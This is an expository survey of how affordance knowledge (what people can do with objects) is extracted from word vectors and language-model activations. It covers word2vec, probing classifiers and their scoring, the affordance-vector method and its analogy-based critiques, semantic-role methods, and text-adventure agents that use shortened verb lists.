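# Affordance knowledge in word embeddings and language-model activations: how it is extracted, probed and interpreted

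## Affordances, word vectors and probes

An affordance is an action that an object or situation makes possible for an agent. For example, a door affords opening and a cup affords drinking. People learn most affordances by handling things, but a program that learns from text has only what people have written. Researchers in language processing have studied how much such a program can learn about possible actions. They have examined word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and the activations of language models, which are lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence. Some researchers have used what they found to guide programs through text adventure games. Others have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers what a person could do with an object.

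### Gibson's affordances and two narrower ones

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. He defined the affordances of an environment as what it "offers the animal", whether good or bad. He meant the word to cover the environment and the animal together, so measuring an object alone can't establish whether someone can sit on it or grasp it. A surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same bench can be a seat for a parent but not for a toddler. Similarly, a five-inch cube is graspable but a ten-inch cube is too wide for the span of a human hand.

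An affordance in this sense does not change with the observer's needs. A postbox affords mailing to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system, even when they have nothing to post. An object also has many affordances at once. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and Gibson insisted that a person can perceive these uses without classifying or naming the stone, whereas methods that work on text have to start from the name.

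In *What can you do with a rock?*, Fulda and colleagues (2017) added and subtracted word vectors to find verbs that go with nouns. They granted that "affordance", at its most general, covers whatever is physically possible under given conditions, but they restricted it to actions that "seem reasonable". This excludes eating a pencil, which is possible but makes no sense. The restriction suits their purpose, which was to stop a game-playing program from wasting turns on silly commands. However, it removes odd but possible actions that Gibson would count as affordances. It also ignores the agent's body, since "reasonable" here means reasonable for people in general. The method misses part of the situation as well. Nobody can open a locked door, as Fulda and colleagues point out, but a query built on the single word "door" returns the same verbs whether or not the door is locked.

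*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) studies how well language models connect objects, properties and actions. It treats affordances as answers to the question "what actions do humans take with an object?" Boots, for example, commonly afford wearing and lacing up. Annotators looked at a photograph with one object marked and chose the three to five actions that came to mind. The researchers kept the three most common. The photograph gives some context, since an annotator can see whether a bottle holds a drink or shampoo, but the procedure misses possible actions that did not come to mind. For negative examples, the researchers drew three verbs at random from those the annotators had not selected, so a "no" in the data means that an action is untypical, though a person may still be able to do it easily.

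In a smaller loss of information, Forbes and colleagues discarded prepositions, so that "pour into" became "pour". Water can be poured out of a container, and a cup can have something poured into it, but both affordances are labelled "pour".

Both working definitions are closer to customary human use than to Gibson's relation. A model could answer every item in such a dataset correctly without any information about who is acting, how big they are or what state the object is in. Customary use is still worth studying, and it may be most of what matters for a household robot or a game player.

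### How word2vec places words

Word vectors build on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

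Word2vec, a software package from 2013, turns this guess into arithmetic. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe the version that most later work relies on, skip-gram with negative sampling. The program starts by giving every word two lists of random numbers, often 300 entries long. The target vector v serves when the word is the one under consideration, and the context vector c serves when the word is a neighbour of some other word. Then the program runs through a large body of text. Suppose it reaches "cup" in "she poured tea into the cup", with a window of five words on each side. "Poured" lies inside the window and counts as a true neighbour. The program also draws a few words at random from the vocabulary to act as false neighbours. For each candidate it computes the probability that the word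 is a true neighbour of "cup":

P(true neighbour) = σ(c · v), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product c · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the quantity

L = −[ log σ(c_true · v) + Σ log σ(−c_false · v) ]

where the sum runs over the false neighbours. Each step moves the vector for "cup" a little towards the context vector of "poured", in proportion to 1 − σ(c_true · v), and a little away from the context vector of each random word, in proportion to σ(c_false · v). Once the program predicts a neighbour well, that neighbour hardly moves the vector any more.

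This is why nouns that take the same verbs end up close together, even though training never compares them directly. "Jug" and "bucket", like "cup", appear near "pour" and "fill", and each occurrence moves the noun's vector towards the context vectors of those verbs.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

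The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using counts of how often three words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, although the second vector is more than twice as long as the first. For "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018. Without dividing by length, frequent words would seem similar to many other words because their count vectors are longer.

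A high cosine between two word vectors can reflect several kinds of relation. Coffee and cups have almost no features in common, but the words are associated because people drink coffee out of cups. According to Jurafsky and Martin, wide context windows tend to favour topical links of this kind over real similarity. Mikolov and colleagues name indifference to word order as an inherent limitation of word representations. In "she poured the coffee into the cup", both nouns have "poured" as a neighbour, and the training step does not record which one received the liquid. The model can learn this only indirectly, from the other sentences in which the two words appear.

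### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

A word2vec vector is static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. The vector for "cup" therefore blends the word's meanings as a drinking cup, a trophy and a unit of measurement in recipes.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, also starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's list something computed from the other tokens (the attention step) and something computed from the list itself (the feed-forward step). A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Word2vec gives "cup" the same vector in "she filled the cup" and "she swept up the broken cup". A transformer also starts with the same list for "cup" in both sentences, but the activations diverge as the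 layers mix in information from "filled" or "broken".

That difference matters for affordances because nobody can usefully pour tea into the second cup. Unlike a static vector for "cup", an activation could in principle encode that fact.

The token at which a researcher reads the activation also matters. Many language models predict the next word from the words before it, so their activation at "cup" in "the cup on the floor was broken" cannot reflect "broken". The researcher has to read a later token. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, does not have this restriction because it was trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*).

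### Probes and their scores

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition of a probe. A model f takes an input x and computes a representation f_l(x) at layer l. A probe g is a separately trained classifier that takes f_l(x) and predicts some property z. The model stays fixed while the probe is trained. The method also works on static vectors, and Belinkov traces it to 2015 studies that used it on them.

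Consider a probe for "can be poured into". A researcher collects several hundred nouns and labels each one 1 if people pour things into the object (cup, bucket, vase) and 0 if they do not (hammer, kite, sandwich). Each noun comes with a vector x, static or taken from a model. The simplest common probe is logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ is the same squeezing function as in word2vec, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. As an invented example with two-entry vectors, suppose w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. If "cup" is (2, 1), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If "hammer" is (0.5, 2), the sum is −1.25 and the probability is 0.22. With a threshold of one half, the probe labels the cup as something to pour into, but not the hammer. The boundary between the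 two labels is flat, and w points towards the containers' side.

A probe with hundreds of weights can fit a few hundred nouns by memorising them, so it should be scored on objects that were absent from training. Forbes and colleagues divided one set of 514 objects into 411 for training and 103 for testing. When the probe is trained on activations, all the sentences about one noun have to go in the same set, or "cup" will appear in both training and testing. Near-synonyms cause a milder form of this problem. Forbes and colleagues merged many similar objects, including eighteen species of bird, but left "couch" in the training set and "sofa" in the test set.

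Accuracy, the share of items that the probe labels correctly, is easy to understand but often makes a probe look better than it is. In the same set of 514 objects, the median property applied to only 60, so a rule that labels every object "no" for such a property is right 88% of the time. This rule is called the majority baseline, and it always predicts whichever label was more common in training.

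F1 is harder to inflate in this way. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" labels that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases that the probe finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a test has 100 nouns, 12 of them containers, and the pouring probe labels 10 nouns "yes", 8 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, only six points above a rule that always outputs "no". Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.73, while the constant rule's F1 is 0.

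A study that covers many actions can combine their scores in two ways, described in Tsvetkov's (2024) lecture slides on text classification. Macro F1 computes a score for each action and averages them, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools the individual decisions for all actions and computes one score from them. If a second probe, for "can be worn", finds 36 of 40 wearable objects and raises 4 false alarms, its F1 is 0.90. The two probes together then have a macro F1 of 0.81 and a micro F1 of 0.86. The micro F1 is higher because the wearing probe contributes more of the positive cases. A wide gap between the two figures usually indicates that a method does well on common actions and poorly on rare ones.

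Some published scores come from a less strict test of what a model already contains. Forbes and colleagues retrained all of BERT together with the classifier, so their BERT results also reflect what the model can learn from the labels.

### Decoding, association and use

A probe like the one for pouring raises three separate questions: whether it can decode the information, whether that information comes from more than word association, and whether the model uses it.

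Decoding is the easiest question to settle. If the probe beats the majority baseline on nouns it was not trained on, the vectors contain information associated with pouring, in a form the probe can extract. A failure is harder to interpret because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

Word association is a serious alternative explanation for a probe's success. "Cup" often occurs near "pour", and a static vector that records this may be enough to get the label right. The natural check is to run the same probe on static vectors and compare the scores, a baseline that Belinkov lists among those in common use. The comparison is sharper with matched sentences whose correct labels differ, such as one about a filled cup and one about a broken cup. A probe given only the static vector for "cup" must label both the same, so it gets exactly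 half of such cases right. A probe on activations can do better, but it may only be detecting the word "broken" nearby. Ruling that out requires sentences in which the cue word is present and the action is still possible, such as one about a cup on a broken shelf.

A probe score cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished and without involving the model's own predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every example of a model's training data, so it could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene on the model's activations. For example, they could change the activation for "cup" along the direction w that the probe found, leave everything else unchanged,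 and check whether the model now gives a lower probability to sentences in which somebody pours tea into a cup.

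## Finding verbs for a noun by vector arithmetic

Fulda and colleagues extracted verbs from word vectors without a probe or labelled objects. They built on a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" seemed to represent gender. Another difference might then represent the relation between an object and what people do with it, and a program could use it to find the verb that is to "sword" as "sing" is to "song".

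### The affordance vector

The method starts from fifteen verb-noun pairs, called the canonical pairs, in which the noun is the verb's direct object: open door, drive car, wear coat, read book, ride horse, climb tree, eat food, drink water, cure disease, heal wound, paint picture, attack enemy, give gift, sing song and say word.

For each pair, the program subtracts the noun's vector from the verb's vector. It then averages the fifteen differences into a single affordance vector:

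a = (1/m) Σ (v_i − n_i)

Here v_i and n_i are the vectors of the verb and noun in pair i, and m is 15. To find verbs for a new noun with vector n, the program lists the verbs whose vectors are nearest to n + a. One pair would be enough in theory, but Fulda and colleagues got better results by averaging several.

They compared the result for "sword" with two other lists. One ranks verbs by how often they appear with "sword" in a nine-word window of Wikipedia text. The other comes from the "CapableOf" relation in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts.

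| Method | Verbs for "sword" |
|---|---|
| Word vectors plus a | vanquish, duel, unsheathe, wield, summon, behead, battle, impale, overpower, cloak |
| Co-occurrence counts | have, make, kill, move, destroy, die, cut, fight, use, be |
| ConceptNet | kill, parry, strike, slash, look cool, harm, fence, thrust, injure, cut |

Raw counts favour verbs that are common overall, which is why "have" and "be" appear in the second list. The ConceptNet list is more specific, but "CapableOf" records what a thing can do, so it is better suited to finding what a sword can do than what a person can do with one. Fulda and colleagues considered their own list at least as relevant as the others. They judged this by reading the lists, without raters or a score.

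The vector list for "sword" mixes several relations. A fighter wields and unsheathes a sword, but beheads and impales an enemy. Both kinds of verb are tolerable if the question is what to do with a sword. The lists for "horse" (gallop, ride, race, horse, outrun) and "king" (dethrone, disobey, depose, reign, abdicate) are harder to defend, because they include verbs such as "gallop" and "abdicate" that describe what the horse or king does, not what people do to it. These verbs should have ranked low if the affordance vector had captured the relation between a verb and its object.

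The method fails on "apple" for a different reason. A static vector combines the company and the fruit, and Wikipedia contains more text about the company. The twelve nearest verbs are apple, package, program, release, sync, buy, outsell, download, install, reinstall, uninstall and reboot. "Eat" is missing, although "eat food" is one of the canonical pairs.

### Why related verbs rank high

A little algebra explains the mixture. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and that the program measures closeness by cosine. The cosine of v and n + a is v · (n + a) divided by the length of n + a. That length is the same for every candidate verb, so it has no effect on the ranking. What remains is

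score(v) = v · n + mean(v · v_i) − mean(v · n_i)

A verb's score is its similarity to the noun, plus its average similarity to the canonical verbs, minus its average similarity to the canonical nouns. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, derived this form for analogies with a single example pair.

Only the first term involves the noun in question. The other two add up to v · a, which is the same for a given verb regardless of the noun. If "wield" outranks "read" for "sword" and the order is reversed for "book", the reversal comes entirely from how similar the two verbs are to the two nouns. A verb can therefore rank high because it is related to the noun in any way at all.

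The canonical pairs also contribute less than they appear to. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so

a = mean(v_i) − mean(n_i)

and it makes no difference which verb goes with which noun. If a careless assistant had paired the same words as "ride song", "drink door" and "eat wound", the affordance vector would have come out exactly the same. The vector contains the difference between fifteen verbs and fifteen nouns as groups. That can still be useful, since all fifteen verbs take an object and the bonus may favour other verbs that do, but the examples do not teach the program that riding goes with horses.

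Here is an invented case with four-entry vectors. The entries stand for contexts to do with horses, drinking and reading, and for contexts typical of verbs. Let there be two canonical pairs:

- drink = (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) and water = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- read = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and book = (0, 0, 1, 0)

The verb vectors average (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8) and the noun vectors average (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting the noun average from the verb average gives a = (0, −0.2, −0.2, 0.8). The new noun is horse = (1, 0, 0, 0).

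| Candidate | Vector | v · n | mean(v · v_i) | mean(v · n_i) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gallop | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.28 |
| ride | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.24 |
| horse | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| drink | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Adding the affordance vector *a* to "horse" raises the score of "ride" more than that of "gallop", but "gallop" still ranks first because it is closer to "horse". Without *a*, the nearest word to "horse" would be "horse" itself, but adding *a* ranks both verbs above it. However, *a* does not distinguish what a rider does from what a horse does.

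No single offset between noun and verb could fit every pair exactly. People ride both horses and bicycles, and if "ride" minus "horse" equalled "ride" minus "bicycle", the vectors for "horse" and "bicycle" would have to be identical. Similarly, people open, close and lock doors, so a single offset would require identical vectors for those three verbs. The affordance vector is at best an average direction, and the offsets for individual pairs vary around it.

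### Controls from research on analogies

Researchers were finding these faults in ordinary word analogies at about the same time. Levy and Goldberg give the example of "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The expected answer is Iraq, but the search returns Mosul, a large Iraqi city. Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is 0.755 and Iraq's is 0.631. The other two terms favour Iraq, because Iraq and England are both countries, but only by 0.034 in total, too little to close the 0.124 gap. The similarity between "gallop" and "horse" can outweigh the rest of an affordance score in the same way.

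Levy and Goldberg multiplied and divided the similarities, where the usual method adds and subtracts them, so that one large term affects the result less. On a standard set of about 19,500 analogy questions, this raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec vectors, and from 45.0% to 68.2% for plain vectors of weighted co-occurrence counts, with no neural training. They concluded that word2vec preserves patterns already in the counts and does not find new ones.

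They also found that the search often repeated the same wrong answers. It returned "Fresno" 82 times as a wrong answer to questions about which state a city is in. For word2vec vectors, 39% of the errors were wrong answers that recurred ten or more times within one relation. An affordance query can fail in a similar way, since a large fixed bonus raises a verb's score for every noun.

Fulda and colleagues did not report the natural control for the "sword" list, which is to leave out the affordance vector and list the verbs nearest to "sword". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the equivalent control on analogies. For "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", his baseline ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of "scream". This baseline was right on 70% of questions about plural nouns, and subtracting the offset that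 the method should add still gave 45%. These scores are high because the singular and plural forms of a noun lie so close together that a search starting from one often finds the other, even without the correct offset.

The offset did matter for most other relations. Across all fourteen types of question, using vectors trained with a window of five words on each side, the full method scored 60% and the nearest-neighbour baseline about 24%. Linzen's results show that the accuracy of vector arithmetic comes partly from words already being neighbours, and that how much comes from this varies between relations and has to be measured.

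Most studies exclude the three question words from the possible answers without saying so. Linzen also tested the method without this exclusion, and the word nearest to the computed point was the third question word in 93% of cases, because the offset is usually too short to move the point away from that word. "Horse" and "apple" appear in their own lists of verbs for the same reason. They could be listed as verbs probably because the software that tagged the corpus mistook some occurrences of these nouns for verbs.

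Reversing the questions about US cities, so that the task was to find a city from its state instead of a state from its city, cut accuracy from 69% to 17%, even though the offset should work equally well in both directions. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing a state, which makes the offsets for different pairs unlikely to match. The problem is worse for verbs and nouns, because each verb goes with many nouns and each noun with many verbs.

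Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder test, with 98,000 questions on forty relations. With vectors from GloVe, another method for learning static vectors from co-occurrence, the offset method was right 26.1% of the time, and 6.0% of the time when words from the question were allowed as answers. It was right 59.5% of the time on inflections such as "follow" and "followed", but 10.2% of the time on dictionary relations such as part and whole.

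Rogers and colleagues sorted the questions by the cosine between the third word and the correct answer. With word2vec vectors, accuracy was 78.1% when that cosine was between 0.7 and 0.8, but 1.9% when it was between 0.3 and 0.4. If the same holds for affordances, the query will find actions that people often write about with the object and miss the others. A cup can be used to trap a spider, for example, but that use is unlikely to bring the vector for "trap" close to the vector for "cup".

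They also showed that the result of using a single offset depends heavily on the example pair it comes from. Of the ten pairs they list for the prefix "re-", only "apply" and "reapply" gave an offset that led from "marry" to "remarry". The offset from "tell" to "retell" led to "betrothed", and the one from "adjust" to "readjust" led to "marrying". This supports the decision by Fulda and colleagues to average over fifteen pairs, though averaging doesn't make the offsets more consistent from pair to pair.

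Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, a method that doesn't use the offset. It trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted, then picks the word of that kind closest to the starting word. For "king", it looks for the closest word in the class of women. LRCos was right 44.3% of the time on the same GloVe vectors, though it still did much better when the answer was near the starting word. The affordance query looks like a cruder version of this method, since it searches only among verbs and favours those that are similar to the canonical verbs and close to the noun.

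The query is still useful because its lists are mostly relevant to the noun and more specific than raw counts, which may be enough to narrow a thousand verbs to a few dozen for a game-playing program. The evidence does not support the stronger idea that one direction in the vector space stands for "what people can do with it". Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared offsets with people's judgments of how similar two relations are and found a good fit for some semantic relations and a worse one for others. Without a comparable test on verbs and objects, we can't tell whether affordances are among the relations that fit well.

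### Sorting graspable nouns from the rest

A player in a text game also has to choose which object to act on. A room description may mention a lamp, a shadow and a cliff, and only the lamp is worth picking up. Fulda and colleagues used a second query to find nouns for things a person can push, pull, grasp, transport or transform.

This query involves no verbs. It draws a line between two nouns and measures where other nouns fall along it. For a noun with vector o, the position is

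p = o · (forest − tree) = o · forest − o · tree

A noun gets a high value if it is more similar to "forest" than to "tree", and a low value if the reverse is true. Fulda and colleagues plotted nouns on this line and on a second one, "mountain" minus "pebble". Small things that people can handle fell in the low corner of the plot, and large, abstract or background things fell in the high corner. For the games, they used only "forest" minus "tree" and chose the noun whose position was closest to that of "tree".

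A tree seems an odd choice for defining graspability, since nobody can pick one up. "Building" minus "brick" also worked reasonably well. In each pair, one word names a place or surroundings (forest, mountain, building) and the other names a single thing found in or around it (tree, pebble, brick). The line may therefore separate objects from scenery more than light things from heavy ones. Fulda and colleagues report no accuracy for it, only the plot and the remark that it gives a rough estimate.

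Whatever the line measures, a noun's position on it is the same for everyone. The word "cube" has a single position, even though Gibson's ten-inch cube is too wide for one hand and easy to lift with two. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022) describes a model that instead learns by interacting with objects in a 3D space, which connects its representations to forces and motion.

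Fulda and colleagues found "big" minus "small", the obvious choice for the line, "utterly ineffective". They concluded that words that name examples of a category work better than words that describe it.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, nevertheless recovered human judgments of size from almost the same line. They defined the line by averaging the nine vector differences between "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They projected the GloVe vectors of animals onto this line and compared the resulting order with people's ratings of each animal's size on a scale from 0 to 100. They did the same for other features, such as danger, speed and wealth, and for other categories, such as cities, sports and professions. Each of the 52 combinations of category and feature they analysed had 25 raters.

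The median correlation between the projections and the human ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among the raters. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost. In 31 of the 52 combinations, including animals by size, both the correlation and a measure of pairwise order were statistically significant.

Grand and colleagues found that both ends of the line are necessary. The median correlation dropped to 0.18 with only the "more" end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and to 0 with only the "less" end. Similarity to "big" reflects many things besides size, and subtracting similarity to "small" cancels much of that. In the verb query, nothing cancels the general relatedness between a verb and the noun.

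The two findings about size are compatible because the tasks differ. Grand and colleagues compared animals with other animals, while Fulda and colleagues needed a line that could sort any noun a game mentioned, including shadows and sunsets. English speakers use "big" and "small" relative to the kind of thing described, so a big mouse is smaller than a small horse. Size words may therefore order the members of one category fairly well but order nouns from different categories poorly.

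Some small things, such as a spark or a small shadow, also can't be grasped. None of the categories in Grand and colleagues' study consists of tools or household objects, and they dropped the closest one, clothing rated by size, because the raters barely agreed with each other.

The choice of words also matters. Grand and colleagues found that, across the features they studied, a line through one pair of opposite words made an average angle of about 57 degrees with the mean of the other eight lines for the same feature. If size is typical, a line from "big" and "small" alone may miss the direction that an average would find. The two teams also used different vectors and judged success differently, one by correlation with ratings and the other by its own impression. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made "big" minus "small" fail.

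### Keeping track of who does what to whom

Word2vec places "horse" near "gallop" without recording that the horse does the galloping. Grammar can supply that information. *Towards Learning Object Affordance Priors from Technical Texts* (2014) proposed mining technical writing to give a robot a first estimate of what objects afford, including objects outside the range of its sensors. Later studies used semantic role labelling, in which a program finds each verb in a sentence and marks who performs the action and what undergoes it. The program labels the horse ARG1 (the thing acted on) in "she rode the horse" and ARG0 (the agent) in "the horse galloped".

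Loureiro and Jorge (2018), in *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling*, built word vectors from semantic roles. They ran a role labeller over about a billion words of Wikipedia and counted how often each word filled each role of each verb. In "John drinks red wine slowly", "John" counts towards the agent of "drink" and "wine" towards the thing drunk. Each entry in a word's vector therefore has a readable meaning, such as "agent of eat" or "thing eaten". Its value is the logarithm of how many times more often the word fills that role than chance would predict, with negative values set to zero.

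To find actions for two words, such as "man" as agent and "cup" as the thing acted on, the program multiplies the weight of "man" as agent by the weight of "cup" as object for each verb, then sorts the verbs by the product. A verb scores only if both words fit. This gives drink, pour and spill. "Doctor" and "patient" give diagnose, prescribe and treat, and "newspaper" and "face" give cover, expose and poke.

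Unlike the affordance vector, the query includes a slot for the agent, so it is slightly closer to Gibson's view of an affordance as a relation between an animal and its environment. However, the agent is given only as a noun, so its height and strength are unspecified.

Role counts are sparse because most words never occur in most roles. To fill the gaps, Loureiro and Jorge replaced each vector with a weighted average over similar words, defined as those with a cosine above 0.5 in an ordinary skip-gram model. "Newspaper" can then get a weight for covering things even if Wikipedia has no sentence in which a newspaper does so. The averaging also reintroduces general word association, and some results are strange. For example, "shop" and "tea" give sell, import and cure.

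Loureiro and Jorge evaluated word similarity but did not score these lists. Filling the gaps raised the correlation with human ratings on one test from 0.611 to 0.687, but an ordinary skip-gram model trained on the same corpus reached 0.751. *Understanding Mental Representations of Objects Through Verbs Applied to Them*, a 2021 manuscript, comes closer to scoring such lists. It derives vectors for objects from the verbs that writers apply to them, then compares its predictions with people's judgments of which verbs fit an object.

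Persiani and Hellström (2019), in *Unsupervised Inference of Object Affordance from Text Corpora*, combined role labelling with ordinary word vectors. They used 142,627 "how to" questions with their answers from Yahoo! Answers because they expected to find more there about everyday handling of objects than in Wikipedia. A role labeller extracted pairs of a verb and the thing acted on, such as "crack" and "egg". They kept pairs that occurred at least seven times and filtered out abstract words.

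They then trained a neural network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to predict verbs from the object's vector. For each object, the network learns a probability distribution over verb vectors. To list verbs for an object, the program samples from this distribution many times and replaces each sample with the nearest actual verb. The most probable verbs for "door" begin with open, pull and put, and those for "knife" with scrape, cut and brush. The list for "wine" begins with pour but also includes melt.

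The network was tested on objects absent from training. A prediction counted as correct if the verb in the test pair was among the network's most probable verbs, and the network scored 0.35 with GloVe vectors. A second method, which copied the verbs of the most similar object in the training data, scored close to zero, worse than a baseline that ignored the object and always predicted the most common verbs.

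Persiani and Hellström concluded that objects with similar vectors need not have similar actions, and that the mapping from objects to actions is non-linear. If they are right, adding the same affordance vector to every noun is too simple. The failure of the copying method is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the method relies on a single neighbour, which may have few recorded verbs. Their finding that the network needed non-linear units to reach high accuracy is more direct evidence. They did not report a score for simply adding an affordance vector on the same test.

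## Text-game agents that use affordance knowledge

Fulda and colleagues judged their verb lists by reading them and by trying them in text adventure games, where a score shows whether the verbs are useful. In these games, the computer describes a scene and the player types a short command, such as "open mailbox" or "eat apple". A parser interprets the command, and the game displays more text in response. Players earn points for making progress but get little information about what earns points.

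### Too many commands to try

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015) distinguishes parser games from games that list the choices or put them in links. A player can go through listed choices one by one. A parser game accepts free text, so a program that knows nothing about objects has no reason to prefer "open window" to "discuss glass".

Fulda and colleagues estimate that English has at least 20,000 verbs and 100,000 nouns in active use, which makes two billion verb-noun pairs. A single game recognises far fewer words, but its commands can also contain prepositions and second objects, as in "put book on shelf". In *Challenges for Automated Affordance Extraction via External Knowledge Database*, Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2023) put the number of possible commands at about 200 billion for the vocabulary of Zork, a 1977 adventure game that researchers still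 use as a test. The parser can interpret only a small fraction of these.

Human players hardly notice the problem because they know what people do with windows and lamps. An agent (a program that plays the game) needs a shortlist of sensible commands, and the agents in this section differ mainly in where they get it.

### From a thousand verbs to thirty

Fulda and colleagues built two agents that learn in the same way but choose from different sets of commands. Both type "look" on every second step and treat the reply as the current state of the game. They remove digits from the reply, because some games print a running score, and then turn the text into a hash, an arbitrary code that is always the same for the same text.

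Next, a tagger picks out the nouns in the text. The baseline agent keeps them all and also adds versions with their adjectives, so "a red pill and a blue pill" gives "pill", "red pill" and "blue pill". The affordance agent keeps at most 15 nouns that pass the "forest" minus "tree" test for graspable things. Fulda and colleagues write that the agent takes the noun nearest to "tree", but in their pseudocode it picks one at random from those that pass.

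The baseline agent uses the 1,000 most common verbs in Wikipedia. The affordance agent runs the affordance-vector query for the noun and keeps only the verbs that are also among those 1,000, which cuts the list to 30. This filter also removes rare verbs, so the agent probably never tries to unsheathe a sword in a game, although "unsheathe" ranked high in the original list.

Both agents always have two more lists, which the researchers wrote by hand. One has 11 movement words, such as "north", "up" and "enter". The other has six verbs that work on most objects in most games: get, drop, push, pull, open and close.

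Suppose a scene contains 20 nouns, and count the movement words as commands on their own. The baseline agent has up to 1,006 verbs for each noun:

1,006 × 20 + 11 = 20,131 commands

The affordance agent has 36 verbs for each of 15 nouns:

36 × 15 + 11 = 551 commands

Each epoch, or attempt at a game, lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents spent half of those typing "look". The baseline agent would therefore need about 40 epochs to try every command once in this single scene, while the affordance agent would need a little over one.

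The agents learn which commands are worth repeating by a variant of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and command a, which estimates the points that the command will eventually bring. After each command, ordinary Q-learning changes that number by

ΔQ(s, a) = α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the number of points just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the commands a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and the discount γ makes distant points count for less than immediate ones. Fulda and colleagues set α to 1 and did not allow a value to fall:

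Q′(s, a) = max( Q(s, a), R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

The rule is modified because games usually award points for an action only once. Suppose "take lamp" earns five points, and the agent later returns to the same scene, types it again and earns nothing. With α at 1 and no further points expected, the ordinary rule would replace the five with a zero. The modified rule keeps the five, so the agent will take the lamp again when the game restarts. This works well in games where the same command always has the same effect, but in a game that involves chance, one lucky result could leave a value permanently too high.

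The agent explores with some probability by typing a random command from its set, and otherwise types the command with the highest value. The probability of exploring falls during training.

### Scores on fifty games

Each agent played 50 games for 1,000 epochs. The affordance agent scored points in 16 games and the baseline agent in 12. Two games crashed and were excluded from the detailed analysis, and no agent scored in 32 others. Among the remaining 16, cutting the commands improved overall performance in 12 games and reduced it in one.

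Fulda and colleagues also ran versions that cut only the nouns or only the verbs. Each version's peak score, its highest in any epoch as a share of the points available, is listed below with the number of commands in the imagined scene.

| Agent | Commands in a scene with 20 nouns | Peak score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20,131 | 4.45% |
| Fewer nouns | 15,101 | 4.33% |
| Fewer verbs | 731 | 23.40% |
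| Fewer nouns and verbs | 551 | 31.45% |

Cutting only the nouns brought no gain, probably because it removed far fewer commands. Going from 20 nouns to 15 removes a quarter of the commands, whereas going from 1,006 verbs to 36 removes more than 96%. A peak score also measures how well an agent finds points, which is where a shortlist should help most, but not how reliably the agent could earn them again.

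To test whether any cut of that size would have helped, whichever verbs remained, Fulda and colleagues gave an agent 30 random verbs in each epoch. They also tried the two other sources from the "sword" comparison, ConceptNet's "CapableOf" relation and co-occurrence counts. For the counts, they kept verbs that had appeared near the noun more than three times. A fourth agent kept all its verbs but received a small bonus for reaching a new state. Over 100 epochs, selecting verbs by word vectors did better in most games. The researchers think this is because the other shortlists left out verbs that the games required.

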